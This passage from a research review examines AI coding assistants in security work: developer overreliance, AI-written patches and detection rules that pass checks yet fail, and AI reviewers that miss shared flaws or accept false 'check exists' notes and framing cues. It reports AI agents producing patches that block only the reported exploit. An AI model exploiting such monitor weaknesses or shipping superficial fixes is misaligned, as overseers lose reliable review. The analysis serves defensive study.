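Few of the experiments recorded in any detail how participants checked the code. Asare and colleagues watched screen recordings and found that participants accepted 84% of Copilot's suggestions, with little difference between the easy problem and the hard one. Participants edited 22% of the suggestions they accepted on the easy problem and 17% on the hard one. One would expect careful reviewers to edit more when the code is harder to get right. Asare and colleagues suggest that participants who struggled with the hard problem wanted any solution that worked and were less concerned about security.

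Sandoval and colleagues traced each flaw in the assisted students' code to its source. The students typed about 60% of the code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the flaws. Almost all the other flaws came from suggestions the students had accepted, and more than half of those flaws were in suggestions they had since modified. Changing a suggestion is therefore poor evidence that someone has checked it for security.

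Sandoval and colleagues also recorded how often the assistant suggested one particular memory error. Among the 24 students whose finished code contained the error, 20 had accepted at least one suggestion with it. These 24 students accepted 53 of the 230 faulty suggestions they saw. Continuing to type counted as rejecting a suggestion, so most rejections probably had nothing to do with the error. The study did not report how often students accepted sound suggestions, so the acceptance rate for faulty ones can't show overreliance.

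Perry and colleagues describe a participant who asked for code to sign a message and received a working answer that relied on an unsafe source of random numbers. The participant fixed a missing line, wrote tests to confirm that the code worked, and submitted it without checking its security. The documentation of the libraries that the assistant chose often warned that they were insecure. However, about 61% of participants with the assistant and 64% of those without it used unsafe random numbers in this task, so the assistant doesn't seem to have caused the mistake.

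The database task is better evidence of automation bias. SQL injection flaws were rare among people working alone and about five times as common among people whose assistant tended to suggest vulnerable code. Presumably, some of the people with the assistant would have avoided the flaw on their own. But Perry and colleagues did not measure what each person would have noticed by reading the code carefully, and one participant admitted to being very weak in JavaScript, the language of the task.

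Lack of time doesn't explain the missing checks in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment. Developers had two hours for both tasks, and those with Copilot finished each in well under half an hour on average. Few used the assistant to look for flaws either. Seven of the 44 mentioned security in their prompts, but five of them had copied the words from the task description. The other two raised it deliberately. One asked Copilot to review the code and received advice about storing credentials safely, but didn't follow it. The second asked it to "double check", and Copilot corrected code that had accepted any certificate.

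The researchers later reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to good security practice. It corrected 13 of the 14 cases where the encryption protocol version was unsafe or unspecified, but added only 42% of the missing server-name checks. It neither added nor mentioned the three protections that every OAuth solution lacked. The developers could therefore have removed some flaws by asking Copilot, but fixing the ones it missed would have required a person who knew what to look for.

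### From preventing flaws to reacting to them

In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched 14 of them work with Gemini's command-line agent, which can edit files and run programs. They argue that assistants shift security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. An engineer who writes a login function by hand has to decide how to handle each input, but one who asks an agent for the function can leave those decisions until later, when the next task also needs attention.

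None of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just discussed it in the interview. Only two found security problems that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that an AI-written function took the user's identity from the request itself, which would let anyone edit another person's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained and got a reply about attacks that flood a server with traffic. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI predicted who would find a problem.

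One engineer in a study by Bappy and colleagues said that with AI tools, "security considerations take a backseat in my head." This is the closest any of these studies comes to a first-hand description of automation bias. But the study had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the engineers did better before they used AI. The tasks were also unpaid exercises that did not mention security, and one participant who was satisfied with the result said it would not have been good enough at work.

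Two experiments that planted bad suggestions give firmer evidence that developers let an assistant's flaws through. As in Microsoft's phishing trial, the researchers knew which output was wrong. Jost and colleagues summarise one experiment, by Oh and colleagues, in which 30 professionals were more likely to write insecure code when their tool had been poisoned to suggest it. Bappy and colleagues describe the other, by Serafini and colleagues, who altered ChatGPT's answers. Developers often trusted insecure suggestions, such as the outdated hash function MD5, and failed to verify them properly.

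Security engineers might do better than these developers, but the results are mixed. In Perry and colleagues' encryption task, participants with security experience copied 9% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 22% for the others. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, developers who reported security experience scored slightly lower than those who reported none (1.95 against 2.20), a difference that could be due to chance. Jost and colleagues counted even a single course as experience, which may be too broad a definition to identify people who would recognise a particular flaw.

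### Coding agents and reviewers

*SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real sessions with coding agents, reports that agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41% of cases. According to the scanner Semgrep, changes written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes written by humans alone, and 3.2 times the rate of changes written by people and agents together. This implies that jointly written changes introduced vulnerabilities at only about 1.2 times the human-only rate.

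This pattern is consistent with people catching flaws when they help write the code and missing them when they don't. But these users chose how to work. They may leave the writing to an agent mainly for prototypes, or because they can't program well themselves, and either would raise the rate of flaws even if human checking made no difference.

None of these experiments tested someone who has to approve code that a colleague's agent wrote. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a study based on 33,596 changes that five coding agents proposed to software projects, notes that researchers lack a systematic understanding of how developers evaluate agents' security work. In a security team, such a reviewer might be the engineer who approves a colleague's AI-written response script before it runs with administrator rights. The engineer has not seen the prompts, and each may be relying on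 the other to check the code.

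## Do AI-written patches and detection rules do what they claim?

A patch or detection rule gives an engineer much less feedback than a script, which at least visibly does something when run. On most days, a working patch or rule looks the same as a broken one. Once an engineer installs a patch, the ticket closes, and many vulnerability scanners stop reporting the flaw because they only read the software's version number. Once a rule goes live, the team adds it to its coverage list, the record of which attack techniques it can detect. None of these steps tests whether the AI-written patch or rule works, so the team can easily believe it is protected when it isn't.

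### A fix that failed for nine years

The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives for Maven, a widely used tool for building software. It originally wrote each file wherever the archive's entry name pointed, so an attacker could use an entry called *../escape.txt* to plant a file outside the intended folder. In 2016 the project added a check that rejected any entry whose full path did not begin with the folder's path.

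*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes what the check missed. If the folder is */tmp/x/target*, the check rejects the reported entry, which resolves to */tmp/x/escape.txt*. But it accepts an entry named *../target_EVIL/f*, which resolves to */tmp/x/target_EVIL/f*, because that path begins with the characters */tmp/x/target* even though it lies outside the folder. More than nine years later, the project fixed the check by comparing against */tmp/x/target/*, with a slash at the end.

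The developers had understood the flaw and put the check in the right place, and their fix did stop the attack in the report. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists other incomplete fixes, including one in PyYAML, a Python library for reading configuration files. That fix addressed one 2020 vulnerability but left a second that let attackers run their own code.

AI-written patches can go wrong in the same way. A team can hold one to five increasingly demanding standards:

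1. *It compiles.* The code is valid, which has no bearing on the flaw.
2. *The existing tests pass.* The program still does what its developers thought to test before they knew of the flaw.
3. *The known exploit fails.* The original attack, such as an archive containing *../escape.txt*, no longer works.
4. *Variants of the exploit fail.* Different inputs that abuse the same flaw, such as *../target_EVIL/f*, no longer work either.
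5. *An expert accepts the patch.* Someone who knows the program agrees that the patch removes the cause and leaves everything else working.

### Compiling and passing the existing tests

Passing the existing tests is weak evidence that a patch fixed a vulnerability, because the vulnerable program usually passes them too. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) tested three generations of Claude models on repairing 112 past security bugs in open-source projects. Between 95% and 97% of the patches passed the existing tests, and the weakest model had the highest rate.

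*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines flaws in applications built on language models. Depending on the agent, between 27% and 44% of the failed repairs passed the existing tests but failed the security tests. An engineer who relied only on the existing tests would have accepted those repairs.

### Blocking the known exploit

In 2025, models rarely wrote patches that stopped an exploit. Wang and colleagues gave 12 models the vulnerable files for 23 flaws in Python software, then ran a working exploit against each patched program. The best model stopped five of the 23 exploits, and the average success rate was about 7%. Most failures happened because the model misjudged where the flaw was, and others because the patch was too malformed to apply.

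*PatchEval* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found similar results on 230 flaws in Python, JavaScript and Go. The best system produced patches that stopped the exploit and passed the functional tests for 53 flaws (23.0%).

*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, on 15 real Java flaws and 41 artificial ones. Each model received only the vulnerable function and had one attempt to fix it. The models repaired the real flaws more often, perhaps because their training data included the published fixes. The artificial flaws may also have been harder to spot, because the published examples are correct fixes with one error introduced, such as a check on the wrong variable, so the code still looks protected.

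These results no longer describe current models. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives scores for PatchEval-Verified, a July 2026 revision of PatchEval's 230 test cases. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, repaired 193 of the 230 flaws (83.9%). Part of the rise from 23.0% comes from changes to the tests. The maintainers rewrote some of the original tests because they accepted only a particular fix and rejected patches that closed the hole in another way. The maintainers also made the exploits stronger, and warn that even a project's official fix may now fail.

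Success also depends on how much information the AI receives about the flaw. On PatchEval-Verified, Codex with DeepSeek-V4-Flash received a description of each flaw and repaired 80%. *ExploreRepair* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) gave Codex with the slightly newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash only the location of each flaw, and it repaired 44% of 169 flaws from PatchEval. Different tests account for some of that gap. The paper's own system, in which three agents investigate separately before others merge their findings, repaired 72% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 40% with GPT-5.6-Luna.

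Outside a benchmark, a team often has no exploit to test a patch against. Tran and colleagues cite a count of 75,807 published vulnerabilities, of which only 4.1% had a public exploit within a year. Unless someone writes an exploit, the team has to rely on the existing tests and on reading the code to judge whether the patch fixed the flaw.

An exploit can also fail without showing whether the patch works, for example when the patched program doesn't build or the exploit times out. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore count such runs as inconclusive and give the patch no credit for them.

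### Blocking variants of the exploit

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 patching agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. On an older benchmark, 22% of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol were near-copies of the developers' published fixes. An agent can't do this with a new flaw, because there is no published fix to copy. To deal with memorisation, the researchers moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code.

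The researchers found variants by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically altered inputs. They kept the inputs that crashed the vulnerable program but not a correctly patched one. They also ran harmless inputs and the project's own tests to check whether a patch had changed the program's normal behavior.

| Agent and model | Known exploit fails | Variants fail too | Normal behaviour is also intact |
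|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, both of these models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

Codex failed on 87 of the 213 flaws. In 81 of those cases, its patch still blocked the known exploit, so an engineer who checked the patches by rerunning that exploit would have caught only six bad ones. Of those 81 patches, 33 left the program open to a variant of the exploit, and 48 stopped the variants but changed the program's normal behaviour.

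These rates probably overstate how often patches for ordinary flaws fail. Shen and colleagues chose cases where the cause lies away from where the program crashes, because agents tend to put a guard at the crash. Incomplete guards of this kind account for 41 of the 81 deceptive Codex patches.

An AI-written patch can stop a reported attack without fixing the underlying flaw, as happened with mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler packed the arguments of some commands incorrectly, so another component later read memory it should not have touched. The developers corrected the compiler, while an AI agent added a check at the point of the crash. The agent's patch stopped the reported attack, which involved text strings, but a similar command on an array still triggered the fault.

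Iranmanesh and colleagues had an AI agent attack each new patch to search for exploit variants. In 41 of 101 runs, the agent found a working exploit after the patch had blocked the original one. When the patching agent then strengthened the patch, the attacking agent broke it again in 37% of cases. Both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so stronger models might write better patches but also find more ways around them. Some of the new exploits may have been close copies of earlier ones, because the researchers did not automatically check that each was different.

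### What experts still reject

A patch can fix a security flaw and still break something that worked. PHP, a language for building websites, has a function called *range* that crashed when it received a number and a list. One AI-written patch stopped the crash by making the function raise an error unless both inputs were text. But the function then also rejected a number paired with a digit in quotation marks, which PHP is supposed to accept, so the patch would have broken any website that relied on that combination.

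When developers fix a flaw, they often add a test that records how the program should now behave. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used these tests as a stand-in for expert review. It examined 2,952 patches written by two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, that had passed the existing tests and blocked the exploit. Of these, 42.3% failed the developers' new tests. For 28% of the flaws, every patch that passed the ordinary checks failed the new tests, across as many as 30 attempts. So even when several patches for the same flaw pass the ordinary checks, that is weak evidence that any of them is right.

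Newer models do better, but their remaining mistakes are harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.0 failed the developers' tests on 63 of the 112 bugs that Le and colleagues used, and rerunning the exploit would have exposed 25 of those failures. Claude Opus 4.7 failed on only 44, but rerunning the exploit would have exposed only 11 of those. An engineer who relies on the exploit test would see far fewer failures from the newer model and might conclude that it rarely fails.

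Developers' tests are also imperfect. They can reject a sound patch that solves the problem differently, as some of PatchEval's original tests did, or accept a bad one. Yu and colleagues compared 1,702 patches that had passed every test with the developers' own fixes. They judged 74% equivalent, but counted 10% as incorrect because they used a makeshift way to get past a security or functional check. Shen and colleagues found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed all their tests had left part of the cause in place.

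AI-written patches can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), which covers a US government competition for systems that find and repair software flaws, reports that 20 of 53 patches by Claude Code passed every automatic check but had faults that only human reviewers noticed. For another agent, the count was 26 of 57. One patch to code that unpacks archives rewrote the links between files when it should only have checked where they pointed. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a similar gap between passing tests and passing human review for ordinary software changes, although maintainers may reject a working change for reasons other than correctness.

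Human-written patches also fail. *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites an estimate that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% not fully fixing the flaw and 5% introducing a new one. This 12% is not directly comparable to the AI figures, which come from collections of selected and often difficult flaws.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested AI-written and official patches on the same programs. For 40 of the 101 flaws they studied, they found an attack that still worked after the project's official fix. Projects later closed 14 of these gaps. On average, a single attempt by Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 78% of the attack routes that the official fixes had closed and 42% of those they had left open.

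### What a detection rule claims

One of the failed patches in *PatchBench* would have affected detection directly. In nDPI, a library that inspects network traffic, the patching agent Buttercup stopped a crash by deleting the code that extracts details of encrypted connections. A security team that installed this patch would no longer see the crash, but it would lose those details, and any detection rule that depended on them would stop firing.

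A language model can write detection rules in several formats, each in seconds. A Sigma rule describes events in log records, and a converter translates it into the search language of the team's SIEM. A YARA rule describes text or bytes to look for in files, which is useful for recognising malware. A Snort rule describes patterns in network traffic.

The five standards for patches apply to detection rules with little change. A rule can be valid code, run without errors, catch a recorded attack, catch variants of that attack, and satisfy an expert who knows what normal activity looks like. The failure rates for patches don't apply to rules, because writing a rule is a different task. Surveys can't provide the rates for rules either, because practitioners can't report failures that no one has noticed.

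Scoring a detection rule by how closely it resembles an expert's version would be misleading. Wei and colleagues object to similarity scores for patches because a patch can look almost identical to the official fix and leave the flaw open, while a very different one can work. The problem is at least as serious for rules, since one wrong word can disable an otherwise perfect copy. A sound evaluation has to run the rule on recorded attacks that the AI did not see while writing it, to measure recall, and on ordinary logs, to measure precision.

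### A rule that never fires

Suppose a team wants to detect intruders who disguise their commands in PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows. Intruders often use an encoded form that PowerShell accepts but people can't easily read. An engineer asks an AI for a rule, and the AI writes one that raises an alert when the *CommandLine* field contains *-EncodedCommand*.

The team's SIEM stores that text in a field called *process.command_line*. The rule is valid, and many SIEMs treat a missing field as a non-match without showing an error, so the rule checks every new event and never finds anything. The AI's summary describes the rule as detecting encoded PowerShell commands, so the engineer adds the technique to the coverage list. One person interviewed by Thurner and colleagues complained of similar mix-ups in AI-written rules.

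A quiet week would not reveal the problem. Suppose such an attack hits the company about once a year, and the engineer starts out 80% confident that the rule works. A working rule would stay silent in about 98% of weeks, and a broken one in all of them. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the rule works after one silent week is

0.8 × 0.98 / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 79.7%.

After a year without alerts, the probability that the rule works is still about 60%, because even a working rule would have had nothing to report in 37% of years. The lack of alerts should make the engineer slightly less confident in the rule. In practice, the engineer can easily take it as a sign that nobody is attacking and become more confident instead.

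Replaying a recorded attack shows within minutes whether the rule works. The engineer feeds the SIEM the log of a real or staged intrusion that used an encoded command, and no alert appears. The engineer then finds the correct field name in the log, and the rule fires after a one-word change.

The repaired rule, like a patch that blocks the known exploit, can still miss variants of the attack. PowerShell also accepts shortened forms such as *-enc*, which the rule doesn't match, so an intruder can evade it by using one. If the engineer adds the short forms, the rule will catch more attacks, but it may also flag legitimate administration tools that encode their commands. The engineer would need to run it on ordinary logs to find out how many false alarms that adds. Even a rule that passes all these tests can stop working if a SIEM update renames the field again.

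## Can a second AI do the checking?

AI produces code faster than people can review it. At Meta, significant lines per change rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer rose by 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell (Adams, Banga and colleagues, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, 2026). An obvious remedy is to have a second AI review the first one's code.

Many software projects already use AI to review code written by AI. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million proposed changes written by AI agents and found an AI review on 248,641 of them. In 208,145 of those cases, the same product had written and reviewed the change. A product may use different models for writing and reviewing, but OpenAI's Codex uses the same underlying model for both, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying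 Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

### When a second checker adds little

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss the same flaws, together they still miss 20%, and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *φm*(1 − *m*),

where *m* is the share each misses alone and *φ* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the two checkers together miss 12%, three times as many as independent checkers would.

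The same arithmetic applies to an AI that writes code and an AI that checks it. If the writer introduces 20% of the flaws a task invites, and the checker independently misses 20% of flaws, 4% should remain. But if the checker misses the same flaws that the writer introduces, all 20% remain. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from one family are prone to this because they share architecture, training data and reward signal. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that AI agents can replace human inspection, acknowledges the risk and suggests using reviewers based on different models.

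Any two checkers, human or AI, will miss some of the same flaws, because some flaws are harder to see than others. The practical question is how much a team can reduce this overlap by choosing a different model.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies, so a team that pairs the two strongest models available may gain less independence than it expects.

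These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often that happens, which the calculation above depends on. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. A security team can investigate whatever any checker flags instead of taking a vote, but it then has to deal with every checker's false alarms.

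In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested pairs of reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. The same model, reviewing in a fresh session, found 56 of the errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together, these two reviews found 85 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two reviews by Claude. The mixed pair missed 43% of the errors. It would have missed 36% if the two models' misses had been independent, so the correlation between their misses was about 0.3.

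Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, finding 76 of the 145 errors compared with 82. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped partly because it was a better reviewer rather than a different one. The measurements are also rough, because a program matched findings to errors by line numbers and keywords, and Song did not check the matches by hand. The mixed pair reported here was among the best of several possible combinations, which found between 45% and 57% of the errors.

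### Can a model find flaws in its own code?

Tests with planted errors can't measure whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. Blain and Noiseux tested this by returning 89 programs to the models that had written them and asking for a security review. Their solver had proven that every program contained a flaw. The models flagged 70 of the 89 programs (79%), with rates from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large. They could evidently recognise many flaws they had failed to avoid when writing, so a model's writing errors and checking errors overlap only partly.

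However, the test included no sound programs, and a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. No model reviewed another model's code either, so the result can't show whether a different reviewer would have done better.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer consistently found a higher share of known bugs in human-written code than in code by Codex. This could be because the reviewer and Codex share weaknesses, or because the bugs that remain in Codex's code are harder to find. The gap was small in use. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of its comments on changes written by people.

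AI reviewers have a harder time judging AI-written patches that pass the existing tests but are still wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a recheck of the results marked 55 as wrong. The models could read the whole project and run their own tests. At high effort, the largest model, Opus 5.5, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches (45%) and rejected two of the 35 correct ones. At low effort, it accepted 67% of the wrong patches.

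A high-effort review cost about 12 cents. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, the review raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%. That is good value, though about one accepted patch in 11 would still be wrong. The reviewer may have done better than these figures suggest, because the bug reports for 32 of the 55 wrong patches may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. These patches fixed ordinary bugs, and security patches could be easier or harder to judge.

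When Shen, Zhang and Wang repeated 20 of the high-effort Opus reviews, none of the verdicts changed, so a second opinion from the same model would have added nothing in those cases. Opus also seemed to have memorized many of Django's official fixes during training. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches in reviews that relied on a memorized fix, compared with 46% otherwise, although differences in difficulty between patches could explain that gap.

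### How AI auditors treat a tool's claims

An AI checker often receives another tool's findings along with the code, much like a person using an automated aid. Liu and Gao studied whether AI checkers verify those findings. They used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from open-source projects, each pair containing a version with a security flaw and the fixed version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors judged functions as vulnerable or safe in 16,572 audits.

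Liu and Gao wrote their own static analyser, which lists a function's risky operations, the checks that protect each one and the protections that are missing. They then changed these notes while leaving the code as it was:

| Condition | Notes given to the model |
|---|---|
| No evidence | None |
| All true | Everything the analyser reported |
| Relevant, true | Only notes about the operations that the fix affects |
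| Irrelevant, true | Only notes about other operations |
| False assurance | Invented claims that the missing check exists (vulnerable version only) |
| False alarm | Invented claims that an existing check is missing (fixed version only) |

In one vulnerable function, nothing prevented an index from being negative. The false note described line 12 as a check for this, but line 12 only returned an error code. A model could refute any of the false notes by reading the function.

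True notes hardly helped. Including all of them raised accuracy by two percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 7). Relevant notes raised it by four to six points, which could be due to chance. To measure the effect of false notes, Liu and Gao compared them with true notes about the same operations. The table shows the first four configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged, true notes | With false assurances | Fixed functions cleared, true notes | With false alarms |
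|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances made deepseek-chat miss more flaws, while false alarms made it more accurate. In its answers, the model typically responded to a false alarm by examining the operation in question, finding the check and clearing the function, which may explain the gain in accuracy. The fall for deepseek-v4-pro is based on only 29 functions and could be due to chance.

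Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly lowered detection of real flaws in four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

Accuracy can hide a model's reliance on the notes, because a model that flags nearly every function has little room to flag more after a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

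*A* = [*P*(safe | false assurance) − *P*(safe | true notes)] − [*P*(vulnerable | false alarm) − *P*(vulnerable | true notes)].

The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers fixed ones. If a model followed both kinds of false note equally, *A* would be zero. *A* averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) across the seven new models and was positive for six of them. Liu and Gao wrote down this prediction before running the seven models but published it only afterwards.

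Most of the models also disputed false alarms much more often than false assurances. In its written answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. The analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial showed the same pattern, but qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often.

Liu and Gao's explanation is that a model searches for a check when told it is missing but stops searching when told it is present. Another possibility is that false assurances are harder to refute, because a model can disprove an alarm by finding one line but has to rule out every line to disprove an assurance. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check each claim by itself, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could refute most false assurances but often did not try during an audit. Difficulty still seems to have played some part,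 since the model refuted every false alarm about a function in 48 of 57 cases but every false assurance in only 36 of 57.

The study is limited because it tested models on short functions without the rest of the program, and most of the models ran with reasoning switched off. It also included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Getting the model to check

Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably work. Liu and Gao first tried presenting each assurance as a claim "to verify". This raised detection of flaws despite false assurances from 64% to 82% on the original functions, and from 38% to 45% on new functions, though the second rise could be due to chance. Telling the model to quote the relevant code before relying on a note helped less. Printing the cited line beside the note made no difference, even though the line contradicted the note.

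Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. In the first call, the model received the function and the analyser's claims, and marked each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear. In the second, it audited the function using the confirmed and unclear claims, plus a list of those that the code contradicted. Liu and Gao tested this method once on 300 new pairs. Under false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002), with no loss when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, it rose from 78% to 84% under false assurances (p = 0.13) and fell by five points when the notes were true, but both changes could be due to chance.

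The 12-point gain for deepseek-chat is larger than its loss from false assurances, which was only about six points on these functions. The list of contradicted claims probably helped the model find the flaw. In earlier tests, removing these claims without listing them gave about half the benefit.

A team that deletes every claim a second AI refutes could also lose many real warnings. When deepseek-chat checked true notes, it wrongly refuted 45% of the warnings but only 2% of the assurances.

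### Authors, instructions and earlier verdicts

The way code is introduced can change an AI reviewer's verdict, even when nobody makes a false claim about the code. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same functions with different introductions. Some described the code's author as a principal security engineer or a new junior developer. Others described the benefits of clearing safe code or the harm from missing a flaw. A third kind stated that an automated analysis had marked the code as safe or vulnerable.

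The wording of the task had the largest effect. On C and C++ code, GPT 5.2's detection rate was 21 percentage points higher when the prompt warned of a security breach than when it mentioned keeping development running smoothly. The difference was 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the difference came from the sentence about smooth development, which lowered detection well below the rate with a neutral prompt.

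The other cues had less consistent effects. Claude's detection rate was 28 points higher after an earlier "vulnerable" verdict than after a "safe" one, but GPT's was nine points lower. Naming a junior developer instead of a senior engineer raised detection by an average of 18 points in the five open models and changed it by less than five points in the three commercial ones.

Whenever a cue led a model to flag more vulnerable functions, the model also flagged about as many more of the fixed ones, so its judgement did not improve. In the terms used earlier for Microsoft's trial, the cues changed the models' criterion but not their sensitivity. When the prompt named a senior author, GPT labelled as vulnerable nine flawed functions that it had cleared, but it identified the actual flaw in only two of them. A team that counts flagged functions could therefore wrongly conclude that a reworded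 prompt had made the model a better reviewer.

This differs from Liu and Gao's result, where alarms and assurances had unequal effects. The kind of information may explain the difference. A model can check a claim about line 12 against the code, but not a general verdict or an author's reputation. Outsiders may also influence some of the text an AI reviewer reads, so a favourable verdict may reflect that influence as well as the code.

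### What an AI checker can add

The models in Shahriar and colleagues' experiment were poor at telling vulnerable functions from fixed ones. Half the C and C++ functions were vulnerable, and precision stayed between 49% and 55%, little better than flagging functions at random. Yet Shahriar and colleagues also note that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, 14 of them of high severity. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had not found them through fuzzing or its long-standing practice of expert code review. An AI checker can therefore find serious problems that existing checks miss.

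The two results are compatible, because telling apart two nearly identical functions without seeing the surrounding program is unusually hard. A reviewer that can read the whole project and run the code can check its suspicions. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could do both.

How much an AI reviewer finds also depends on how its makers balance missed flaws against false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models frequently judged correct code to be faulty. OpenAI tuned its reviewer to avoid false alarms so that people would not stop using it, and accepted that it would miss somewhat more real bugs. This tuning makes each comment more believable, but a review without comments becomes weaker evidence that the code is safe. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean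 review as a guarantee.

An AI reviewer can also appear effective because the changes it reviews are safer to begin with. Meta lets an automated system approve some changes without a human, using an AI reviewer as one of several checks. Adams and colleagues report that changes handled by the system caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes. But the system selects changes that another model rated low-risk, so most of them would probably have been harmless without any review.

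An AI reviewer adds the most when people keep checking as they did before. Suppose a human and an AI each miss 20% of flaws, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses. Together they miss about 9%. If the human sees the AI's clean review and stops reading the code, the team misses 20%, the same as before it had the AI.

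## When does AI-assisted defence raise net security?

Whether an AI makes a security team better off depends on what the team would have done without it and on what people stop doing once they have it. A team can therefore benefit from an AI that makes many mistakes, or be worse off with one that makes few.

Net security compares two versions of the same team on the same budget, one with AI and one without. Over a year, the AI changes the team's expected losses in four main ways:

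net gain = *LT* − *EF* − *CA* + *VH*.

*T* is the number of extra threats the team catches, *F* the number of extra flaws it puts into use through its own code and configurations, *A* the number of extra harmless items it treats as threats, and *H* the number of hours the AI frees. *L*, *E* and *C* are the average losses from a missed threat, a flaw and a needless response. *V* is the loss the team could prevent in an hour of other work. *T*, *F*, *A* and *H* can each be negative. Licence fees and time spent checking the AI's output reduce *H*, because both come out of the same budget.

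None of the studies described so far measured all four for one team. Microsoft's phishing trial comes closest for triage, because its results allow rough estimates of everything except flaws.

### Recall with and without the AI

Let *r* be the AI's recall. In the trial, where Bono planted wrong verdicts among right ones, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts confirmed 88% of the threats it had flagged and caught 54% of those it had wrongly cleared. Analysts without AI caught 82% and 83% of the same two groups. A team's overall recall is therefore

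- with full review of every verdict: 0.88*r* + 0.54(1 − *r*)
- with auto-closing: 0.88*r*
- without AI: 0.82*r* + 0.83(1 − *r*)

| AI's recall (*r*) | Full review | Auto-closing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

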